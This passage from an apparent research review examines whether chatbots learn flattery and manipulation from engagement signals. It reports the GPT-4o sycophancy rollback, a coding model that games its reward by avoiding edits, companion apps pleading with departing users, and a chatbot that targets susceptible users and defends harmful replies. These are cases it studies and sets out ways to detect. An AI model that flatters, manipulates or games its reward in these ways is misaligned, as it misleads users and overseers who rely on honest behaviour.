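Irvine and colleagues don't report how many of the selected replies contained questions, cliffhangers, flattery or emotional appeals, so their results don't show what kept people talking. Choosing among four drafts limits how common any tactic can become. If 5% of drafts ended on a cliffhanger and those drafts were always chosen, about 19% of the replies users saw would end on one. The company also planned to train the chatbot itself on user conversations.

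A goodbye tends to earn a heart from Meta's users, but at Chai it would usually count against a reply because it invites the user to stop writing, while a follow-up question would usually help by inviting an answer. Companion apps that plead with users who try to leave would also do well by Chai's measure, as long as the pleading works. Knowing which tactics to look for in a chatbot therefore requires knowing which reaction its developer rewards. "Engagement" is too vague a description, since it can mean hearts, long conversations or return visits.

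### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, and people soon complained that it praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

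OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that, as well as flattering users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong with its behaviour. They changed its hidden instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and the next day they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

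The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

Those numbers were poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's user tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs ratings of the same kind, so the tests were not independent of the training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will tend to do well on a test of approval.

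Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. In tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users in extravagant language.

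So user reactions may have shaped the model twice, once in training and again when OpenAI chose which candidate to release. That choice can favour a tactic even if no training reward counts return visits. Krueger and colleagues had found something similar in a small game, where repeatedly keeping the best-performing agents led to behaviour that the reward rule did not encourage. OpenAI's choice also fits the contrast between Meta and Chai. Training on hearts had led Meta's chatbot to end conversations, while the version of ChatGPT that did best on daily return visits tried to prolong them.

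### How far the thumbs explain the flattery

In its two posts, OpenAI attributes the flattery only partly to user feedback. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it lists several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and concludes that each "may have played a part". It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

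An added reward can have this effect even when the main reward penalizes flattery as much as before. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If those ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weight rises to 0.6, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training favors it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

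OpenAI's two posts seem to conflict. In the first, the company describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an established part of how it trains its models. In the second, it describes a reward based on those ratings as an addition in the April update. The descriptions could both be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in a weaker or less direct way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, and the extra reward in April can't explain flattery that was already there in March.

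Other user signals might explain some of it. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT asked users to make these choices millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users presumably liked them mostly for other reasons.

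Flattery in GPT-4o probably counts as an unrequested tactic. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it, and the company found the new version noticeably more sycophantic than the old one. However, OpenAI also wanted a supportive personality, and it has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the extra reward. Meta made that kind of comparison for hearts, so its result, though much less dramatic, is better evidence about cause.

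OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret, but it may not remove flattery that people keep enjoying. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Even after months in which they could have changed their minds, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day (Fortune, 2026).

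A small share of users can also suffer most of the harm, as in the simulations where chatbots gave bad advice to only 2% of users. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much any one training signal contributed.

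In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target like that affects which version a company will want to release, even though it doesn't specify a training reward.

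### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude show what training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward, but not what such training has taught a model, because they discuss it only as a risk. They sorted troubling conversations by whether Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. In a week of conversations from December 2025, severe cases of the first kind occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, the second in about 1 in 2,100 and the third in about 1 in 6,000.

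Conversations with moderate or severe potential received above-average approval for all three kinds and across topics, so the pattern isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, sometimes emphatically. It replied "CONFIRMED" to people who believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. It invented false information less often. If engineers trained a model on these ratings, unearned agreement would therefore be a more obvious tactic to check for than fabricated facts.

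Anthropic stresses in its summary that users took an active part. They asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer. This affects which tactics count as unrequested. A script that a user asked for was requested, even if sending it turns out to be a mistake, but flattery is unrequested when the user asked for an honest opinion and got automatic agreement.

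The "disempowering" category also includes some advice that seems harmless. In one of the study's invented conversations, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Two replies advise eating and then returning to work, but one is more commanding and the other hands the decision back to the user. Sharma and colleagues classify the more commanding reply as disempowering. Anthropic's general reward model scored it at 0.838 and the other at −0.139. Many hungry people would also prefer the more commanding reply, so high approval for "disempowering" replies may partly reflect a reasonable wish for a direct answer.

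The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour declined from one model generation to the next, so the increase may have more to do with who gave ratings or how openly people discussed their problems. The researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

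### Newer uses of live feedback

Some companies now feed users' reactions back into training much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor can release a new version of its model every five hours, using rewards based on how programmers responded to the last one. In a live test, the method led programmers to keep a 2.28% larger share of the model's edits and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

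Cursor's model also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. Clarifying questions are often good practice, so a single conversation would not have revealed the problem. Meta's training had made such questions rarer, also because of a quirk in the reward.

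Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get something done will notice when it isn't happening. But the real users who tested GPT-4o liked the flattering version. The argument is good for code, which a programmer can run, but weaker for a conversation about a relationship or a business idea, where a flattered user has no quick way to find out that the praise was empty.

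A user's request for a new reply can be hard to interpret. Chai's researchers treated it as a sign that the old reply was unsatisfactory. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, MiniMax, which makes the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that users press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want the moment to be perfect. A reward model that counted every press as a complaint could teach a chatbot to avoid the scenes its users cared about most. If the reward model instead learned which confessions users kept, it could make the chatbot better at telling each user what they hoped to hear.

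## Were the tactics learned from the signal or already in the model?

Outsiders can rarely compare matched versions of one chatbot, trained with and without a reward for hearts, as Meta could. They see a finished product that flatters or pleads, and they usually don't know how the company trained it.

A model's use of a persuasion tactic has at least four possible explanations. The model may have learned the tactic from human text, which includes many advertisements, sales pages and romance stories. It may have learned it in ordinary preference training, where paid raters choose the better of two replies. The operator may have asked for it in hidden instructions or a character description. Or the model may have learned it from an engagement signal. The table pairs each explanation with an observation that would favour it.

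| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The tactic is common in a model that has only learned to imitate text |
| Preference training | The tactic becomes more common after training on raters' choices |
| Operator's instructions | The tactic disappears when someone removes the instructions |
| Engagement training | The tactic becomes more common as the weight on clicks, likes or return visits grows, with everything else unchanged |

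The explanations can also combine. For instance, a model might occasionally use guilt trips it learned from fiction, and training that rewards return visits might then make it use them regularly.

### Fake reviews for a shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to build web pages for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product page and half a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. They then asked ChatGPT twice to change the page to sell more of the shop's own sneaker or get more sign-ups. The researchers excluded anyone who asked for a particular design change or used words such as "force", so the methods came from ChatGPT.

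Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive designs, and the other six contained eight in total. All 20 final versions contained at least one, and the total rose to 101. These included 18 discounts, 11 sets of endorsements or testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and 7 low-stock warnings, all with made-up details. Only one reply came close to a warning, with the remark that a pre-ticked sign-up box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

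The researchers also gave five participants' prompts to two other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash's final pages contained 5 deceptive designs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained 22, compared with 30 in ChatGPT's.

The increase from 8 to 101 happened within single conversations, so no training took place. Asking for more sales brought out methods that the model already knew, most likely from the many real shops that use them. Some of these methods, such as making the shop's own shoe more prominent, are an obvious response to the request, but invented reviews go well beyond it. The study had no control group with requests for other kinds of changes, so some of the increase may have come from the pages becoming more elaborate.

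In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) included such a control. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 write 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as carts and search panels. A third of the prompts set business goals such as maximising sales, a third set usability goals, and the rest set neither. Interaction designers labelled every part, and their labels agreed well (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

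With no stated goal, 52.5% of the parts contained a deceptive design. Business goals raised this to 68.3%, and usability goals lowered it to 46.7%, though that drop could be due to chance. The definition of a deceptive design was broad, and about a third of the instances were either colours chosen to encourage action or missing information, such as a sign-up form without a privacy policy.

The models also used a different mix of deceptive designs from human designers. Social pressure, including urgency and claims about other customers, made up 91% of the deceptive designs in an earlier survey of real shopping sites, but only 14% of those the models produced. A model that only copied existing shops should have produced a mix closer to theirs. Part of the difference is probably because the models were writing separate parts of pages, which leave little room for testimonials. ChatGPT used many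 testimonials when it wrote whole pages for the shoe shop.

Both studies therefore suggest that the tactics came mainly from imitation and that the operator's goal made them more common. They can't rule out that preference training also contributed, because neither tested the models at an earlier stage.

### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 chatbot models with 660 prompts in six categories of dark patterns. They wrote some prompts by hand and used language models to generate more. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged the answers, and human experts reviewed samples. The table gives the share of answers that showed each pattern.

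| Pattern | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | GPT-4o, 52% | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, 94% |
| User retention: fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% | Llama 3 70B, 97% |
| Harmful generation: for example, writing misinformation | 55% | Claude 3 Opus, 15% | Mistral 7B, 86% |
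| Anthropomorphisation: presenting itself as a person | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% | Mixtral 8x7B, 76% |
| Brand bias: favouring the developer's products | 29% | Mistral 7B, 1% | GPT-4, 64% |
| Sycophancy: reinforcing the user's views, even slightly dishonestly | 13% | Claude 3 Opus, 1% | Mistral 7B, 32% |

The researchers designed the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the overall average of 48% isn't an estimate of how often people encounter them. Writing misinformation on request isn't a persuasion tactic aimed at the user.

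Kran and colleagues tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so those instructions can't explain the results. Models from the same developer tended to get similar scores, which suggests that something in each company's training matters. That could be the text, the raters or an engagement signal, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

In their abstract, Kran and colleagues describe some models as "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". But brand bias alone doesn't show that a developer designed the model that way. GPT-4 might rank ChatGPT first simply because so much of its training text discusses ChatGPT.

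The judges weren't entirely neutral, since the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did. Shi and colleagues also object that a model's verdict doesn't show whether users notice a pattern. In their interviews, people often overlooked flattery or accepted it as normal politeness.

### Persuading without being asked

*DarkBench* covers models from 2024 and earlier. *Spontaneous Persuasion* covers several newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compares their replies with popular Reddit comments on the same questions. All but 3 of 7,657 model replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments. The models' replies were longer, which probably explains some of the gap.

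The models also used logical appeals more often than people did, in 68.9% of replies compared with 22.6% of comments. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and only people made threats. Compliments were about equally common in both. If the models were just imitating how people give advice online, their mix of techniques should be closer to people's, so later training or other kinds of text must have shaped the models' style. The rates for rarer techniques are less certain, because agreement between the two human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally.

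Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested imitation directly in *Emergent Persuasion*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate 1,014 persuasive arguments on harmless topics, after removing every deliberately deceptive argument. They then tested the model on 600 claims with simulated users who doubted the claims. They did not instruct the model to persuade during the test.

| Type of claim | Attempts to persuade, before training | After training |
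|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

The training used no clicks, ratings or other rewards. A company that trains a model to imitate honest sales copy could therefore end up with one that also argues for things nobody wanted it to promote. Each training example had a claim as the user's message and an argument as the reply, so the model may have learned to argue about any claim it is given. The experiment used one model and one training run, so the smaller changes could be noise. The baseline column shows that the model was already attempting persuasion on most controversial issues before this training.

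Results on more recent models suggest that tactics depend on the situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models in 13,590 scenarios, including sales, bargaining and debate. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This is evidence against some models simply being more manipulative than others, since their rankings would then be similar across tasks. In settings where a model could gain by misrepresenting its future actions, deception depended mainly on the reward for manipulating and on how far the user tolerated it. A company could therefore change its chatbot's tactics by changing the chatbot's instructions, without retraining the model.

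*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separated an operator's goal from its choice of tactics. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health. In one condition, its instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but no manipulative techniques, and prohibited deception.

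Akbulut and colleagues regard the second condition as closer to the model's own tendency to manipulate, but the model was still instructed to push people towards one side without telling them. Measuring what it does unprompted would also require conversations in which it had no such goal. The researchers also found that using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so an engagement signal would not necessarily reward a common tactic.

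### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers independently labelled 200 replies from each app. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye.

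| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

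| Companion's reply | Further messages | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

People stayed in the conversation mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot.

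Training on return visits might still discourage such replies, because in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Losing users could cancel any profit from the extra minutes.

None of this shows where the replies came from. One companion wrote that it grabbed the user by the arm, which reads like role-play fiction that a model could easily have imitated. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character described as jealous will probably act jealous. If users prefer clingy characters, those characters will also rise in the app's rankings without any change to the model.

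Engagement training could also explain the tactics, but the differences between the apps don't show that it does. Chai has described choosing replies by whether they would keep users writing, yet it had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five apps that used them. This doesn't rule out engagement training, because Chai may have changed its methods since 2023 and its competitors may use similar ones.

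De Freitas and colleagues interpret Flourish's result as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. That is plausible, and the result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. But Flourish may differ from the other apps in its model, instructions and training as well as its aims, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### How much do raters teach flattery?

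For years, researchers mostly blamed sycophancy on preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential source for this view, analysed the choices of people who had compared pairs of replies for Anthropic. It used 23 features of each pair, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, to predict which reply people preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

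Raters can thus reward agreement, but that doesn't show how much preference training adds to what a model already does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Each started as a base model that had only learned to predict text, then learned to imitate written answers, and then trained on preferences between replies.

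The researchers measured sycophancy with three tests, with higher scores meaning more of it. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures overly validating or evasive advice.

| Test and model | Base model | After imitating answers | After preference training | Finished model |
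|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
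| Validating advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Validating advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Validating advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the validating advice appeared while the models were learning to imitate answers. The base models already abandoned correct answers readily, and all three finished models did so less often.

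This is strong evidence that a model can be very sycophantic without any training on clicks or likes. But it doesn't fully rule out the raters' influence, because many of the answers these models imitated were written by larger models that had gone through preference training. The raters' tastes could have reached the smaller models through those answers. A habit that one company's chatbot learned from likes could spread in the same way to a model that wasn't trained on likes.

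Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined which replies people prefer, separating justified agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. Much of the preference for agreeable replies was for agreeing with users who were right. In the Anthropic dataset that the 2023 study used, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

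The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among Anthropic's raters and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Ordinary users' votes are closer to an engagement signal than paid raters' judgments are, so training on users' reactions might encourage flattery that paid raters would barely reward. However, the people in these datasets also asked different questions.

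Some companies use a language model to rate responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the instructions given to such a model can also lead to unwarranted agreement. When the instructions emphasised values like supportiveness, a small Llama model ended up agreeing inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

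A model can also become more flattering without further training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A chatbot that becomes more flattering after a company adds a memory feature may therefore have learned nothing new. Some of GPT-4o's flattery may have arisen the same way, since the April 2025 update also involved memory.

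### Which baseline?

The web pages and the open models' sycophancy point mostly to imitation. *DarkBench* rules out only the operator's instructions as an explanation, and the companion apps' farewells are consistent with all four explanations. None of these studies compared a model before and after training on an engagement signal, so they can't show how much that training contributed to the tactics.

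Talkie resisted 57% of goodbyes. To find out how much of that came from any engagement training, researchers would need to test the model from just before that training, with the same characters and instructions. If the earlier model resisted 50% of goodbyes, the training would account for only 7 points, whereas if it resisted 5%, the training would account for nearly all of the behaviour. The training could even have made Talkie resist less often, just as training on simulated likes made Llama's posts less likely to contain unsourced numbers.

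OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 21.9 points more often when finished than as a base model. Imitating answers added 8.0 points, preference training added only 2.2, and the other 11.7 came from a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, without any person's approval. Someone who compared only the base and finished models might therefore wrongly blame the raters for the whole increase.

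## How can such tactics be detected?

A company has to compare the trained model with its baseline, and rule out other reasons for any difference, to find out what training on an engagement signal added. This works best for tactics that somebody has thought to look for. Researchers have developed ways to search for others, but these methods miss a good deal. Finding out whether the tactics harm users requires tests with real people.

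### Comparing a model with its baseline

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether training on clicks taught its model to invent product details. It could take the following steps.

| Step | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Save the model as it was just before the click training | The model already used the tactic this often |
| Give both models the same inputs, instructions and settings | Different products or hidden instructions caused the difference |
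| Label the outputs in random order, without showing which model wrote them | The judge expected the trained model to behave worse |
| Have people label a sample from each model | The judge makes more mistakes with one model's style |
| Compare several strengths of optimisation, and a copy trained on shuffled clicks | Any further training, or one unusual run, would have done the same |
| Remove the tactic from some outputs and score them again | The tactic spread only because it accompanied something else that won clicks |

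Many of the inputs used to test a model should come from its training data, because a tactic may appear only with the kind of customer or product for which it got clicks. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can run this check, since outsiders don't have its training data.

For the shuffled copy, the shop keeps the same advertisements and amount of training but assigns the click counts at random. If invented details become just as common in this copy, the clicks did not cause the increase. Further training can have large side effects. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on risky financial advice whose replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. Such a change in length can alter the number of tactics per reply, so an audit should also count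 them per hundred words.

Another test is to vary the strength of optimisation. A tactic that the signal rewards should become more common as optimisation gets stronger, as goodbyes did in Meta's chatbot when the weight on hearts increased. Two runs with identical settings can differ, so the shop should repeat the training at each strength if possible.

For the last step, the shop could delete "only two left" from an advertisement, leave the rest unchanged and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Replacing the phrase with a neutral one of the same length would show whether length affects the score. These comparisons test only the phrase's effect on the reward model's score. To learn whether the phrase increases clicks, the shop would have to show both versions to customers.

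Asking the model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for these methods. When Williams and colleagues confronted a trained chatbot about tailoring harmful advice to particular users, it usually refused to continue or "admitted" to the tailoring. When they asked it to justify harmful replies, it consistently argued that the replies were harmless.

### Checking the judge

Language models are often poor judges of fabrication when asked about it too directly. Wei and colleagues' judge could not reliably identify invented evidence when simply asked to, so they had it list the real evidence the prosecutor had used, then any specific fact the prosecutor had added that was not in the record, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. The judge put opinions, inferences and doubtful cases in a separate category that did not count as fabrication. This reduces false alarms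 but probably misses some vague inventions.

The human reviewers, who had seen this judge's verdicts, agreed with 95% of them. But most verdicts were "no", so two judges answering independently at the same rates would have agreed about 74% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.81, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the six most common tactics it was 0.78.

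Even a fairly good judge can obscure a real change when the tactic is rare. Suppose the true share of advertisements with invented details triples from 1% to 3%. If the judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of honest texts, the measured share will rise from 2.8% to 4.3%, an increase of only about half. Detecting that increase takes nearly three times as many outputs as with an error-free judge.

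Errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can create an apparent increase where none exists. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the baseline's honest advertisements but 4% of the trained model's, perhaps because the trained model's are livelier, the reported rate will rise by about two points even if the trained model invents no more than the baseline. Hiding the models' names from the judge doesn't prevent this, so people have to check outputs from both models.

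Checking how often a judge wrongly flags honest texts requires many such texts. If people confirm that the judge made no mistakes on 600 of them, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%. El and Zou's check of their sales judge included only ten honest texts.

### How many outputs are enough?

If a tactic appears in a share p₁ of the baseline's outputs and p₂ of the trained model's, the number of outputs needed from each is roughly

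n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.

In El and Zou's results, the number of outputs needed to detect a rise varies widely. Unsourced numbers in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and detecting a rise that large takes about 500 outputs per model. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, which takes about 13,000 outputs per model to detect. El and Zou had 1,024 pitches per model, which gave them only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if there was a real rise of that size.

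Comparing two models' outputs on the same inputs can reduce the number of outputs needed to detect a difference. The judge flagged populist language in 273 of the baseline Qwen's 1,024 speeches and 306 of the trained model's. If all the speeches were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. But both models wrote about the same candidates. Suppose the judge flagged both speeches for 200 of them. It would then have flagged only the baseline's speech for 73 candidates and only the trained model's for 106. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

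Looking for many tactics at once increases the risk of false alarms. An audit of 42 tactics with a 5% threshold will report about two changes even if training changed nothing. Dividing the threshold by 42 fixes this, but the first example would then need about 1,050 outputs instead of 500. Alternatively, auditors can use one set of inputs to find suspicious changes and a fresh set to confirm them.

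### Looking for harm to a few users

Suppose 2% of users encounter a manipulative tactic in 80% of their chats. The tactic then appears in 1.6% of all chats, and a random audit of 100 chats has a 20% chance (0.984¹⁰⁰) of missing it. An audit that finds it will usually turn up only one or two cases, too few to show an increase over the baseline. Auditors need to sample 186 chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

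If auditors knew who the targeted 2% of users were, two chats would give a 96% chance of finding the tactic. In practice, they may have only a rough clue. For example, 8% of users might write messages that suggest they depend on the chatbot, and this group might include all of the targeted users. The tactic would then appear in a fifth of the group's chats, so 14 chats would give a 95% chance of finding it.

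A model may identify susceptible users by a trait with no obvious link to vulnerability. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to pick out its targets by their favourite colour. Auditors should therefore group users by all the information available to the model, including saved memories and writing style, as well as by signs of vulnerability. They can also send the same message with different user notes attached. If the advice changes from a warning to encouragement, and the change holds up over repeated samples, the notes must have caused it.

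Judges can miss some targeted tactics even when auditors sample the right users. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognise open encouragement of drug use or extreme political views, but could miss subtler behaviour, such as steering a user away from a booking after an error. To catch these cases, the judge needs information that the user couldn't see, including the error message.

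### Finding unlisted tactics in the signal

A list of 42 tactics can't include one that nobody has thought of. One way to find such tactics is to check, before training, which features of a text predict clicks or high ratings. Asking a language model to guess these features is unreliable, since Jung and An found that an untrained model favoured question headlines that readers avoided.

A *sparse autoencoder* can find such features without being given a list of them. Another model first turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning but that people can't interpret. The autoencoder, a small neural network, converts this into a second list in which only a few entries are nonzero, then tries to rebuild the first list from the second. Because it can use only a few entries for each text, each entry tends to stand for a recognisable idea.

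In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues applied this to Upworthy's headline tests. They selected the 20 features that best predicted clicks. For each one, they showed a language model headlines where the feature was strong and headlines where it was weak, and had it describe the difference. They also proved that a description that closely matches its feature must predict clicks almost as well as the feature does.

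Fifteen of the 20 descriptions still predicted clicks in tests that the method had not used, compared with one, three and five for three rival methods. Headlines won more often when they mentioned surprise or shock, or an embarrassing situation. They won less often when they asked the reader a question or described something good for a community. Sudhir's headline writer came to use "shocking" in more than four headlines out of ten. The result for surprise or shock suggests that such language did win clicks at Upworthy, although the feature covers more than that one word.

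The 20 descriptions together had an *AUC* of 0.69, which is the chance that they score a random winning headline above a random losing one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1, so much of what made headlines succeed remained unexplained.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extended the method to people's choices between two chatbot replies. They trained the autoencoder on the difference between the replies and adjusted for length. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In Anthropic's dataset of paid raters' choices, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. The researchers warn that a model trained on such data may learn to avoid admitting doubt, so a developer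 could check whether the data favors overconfidence before training.

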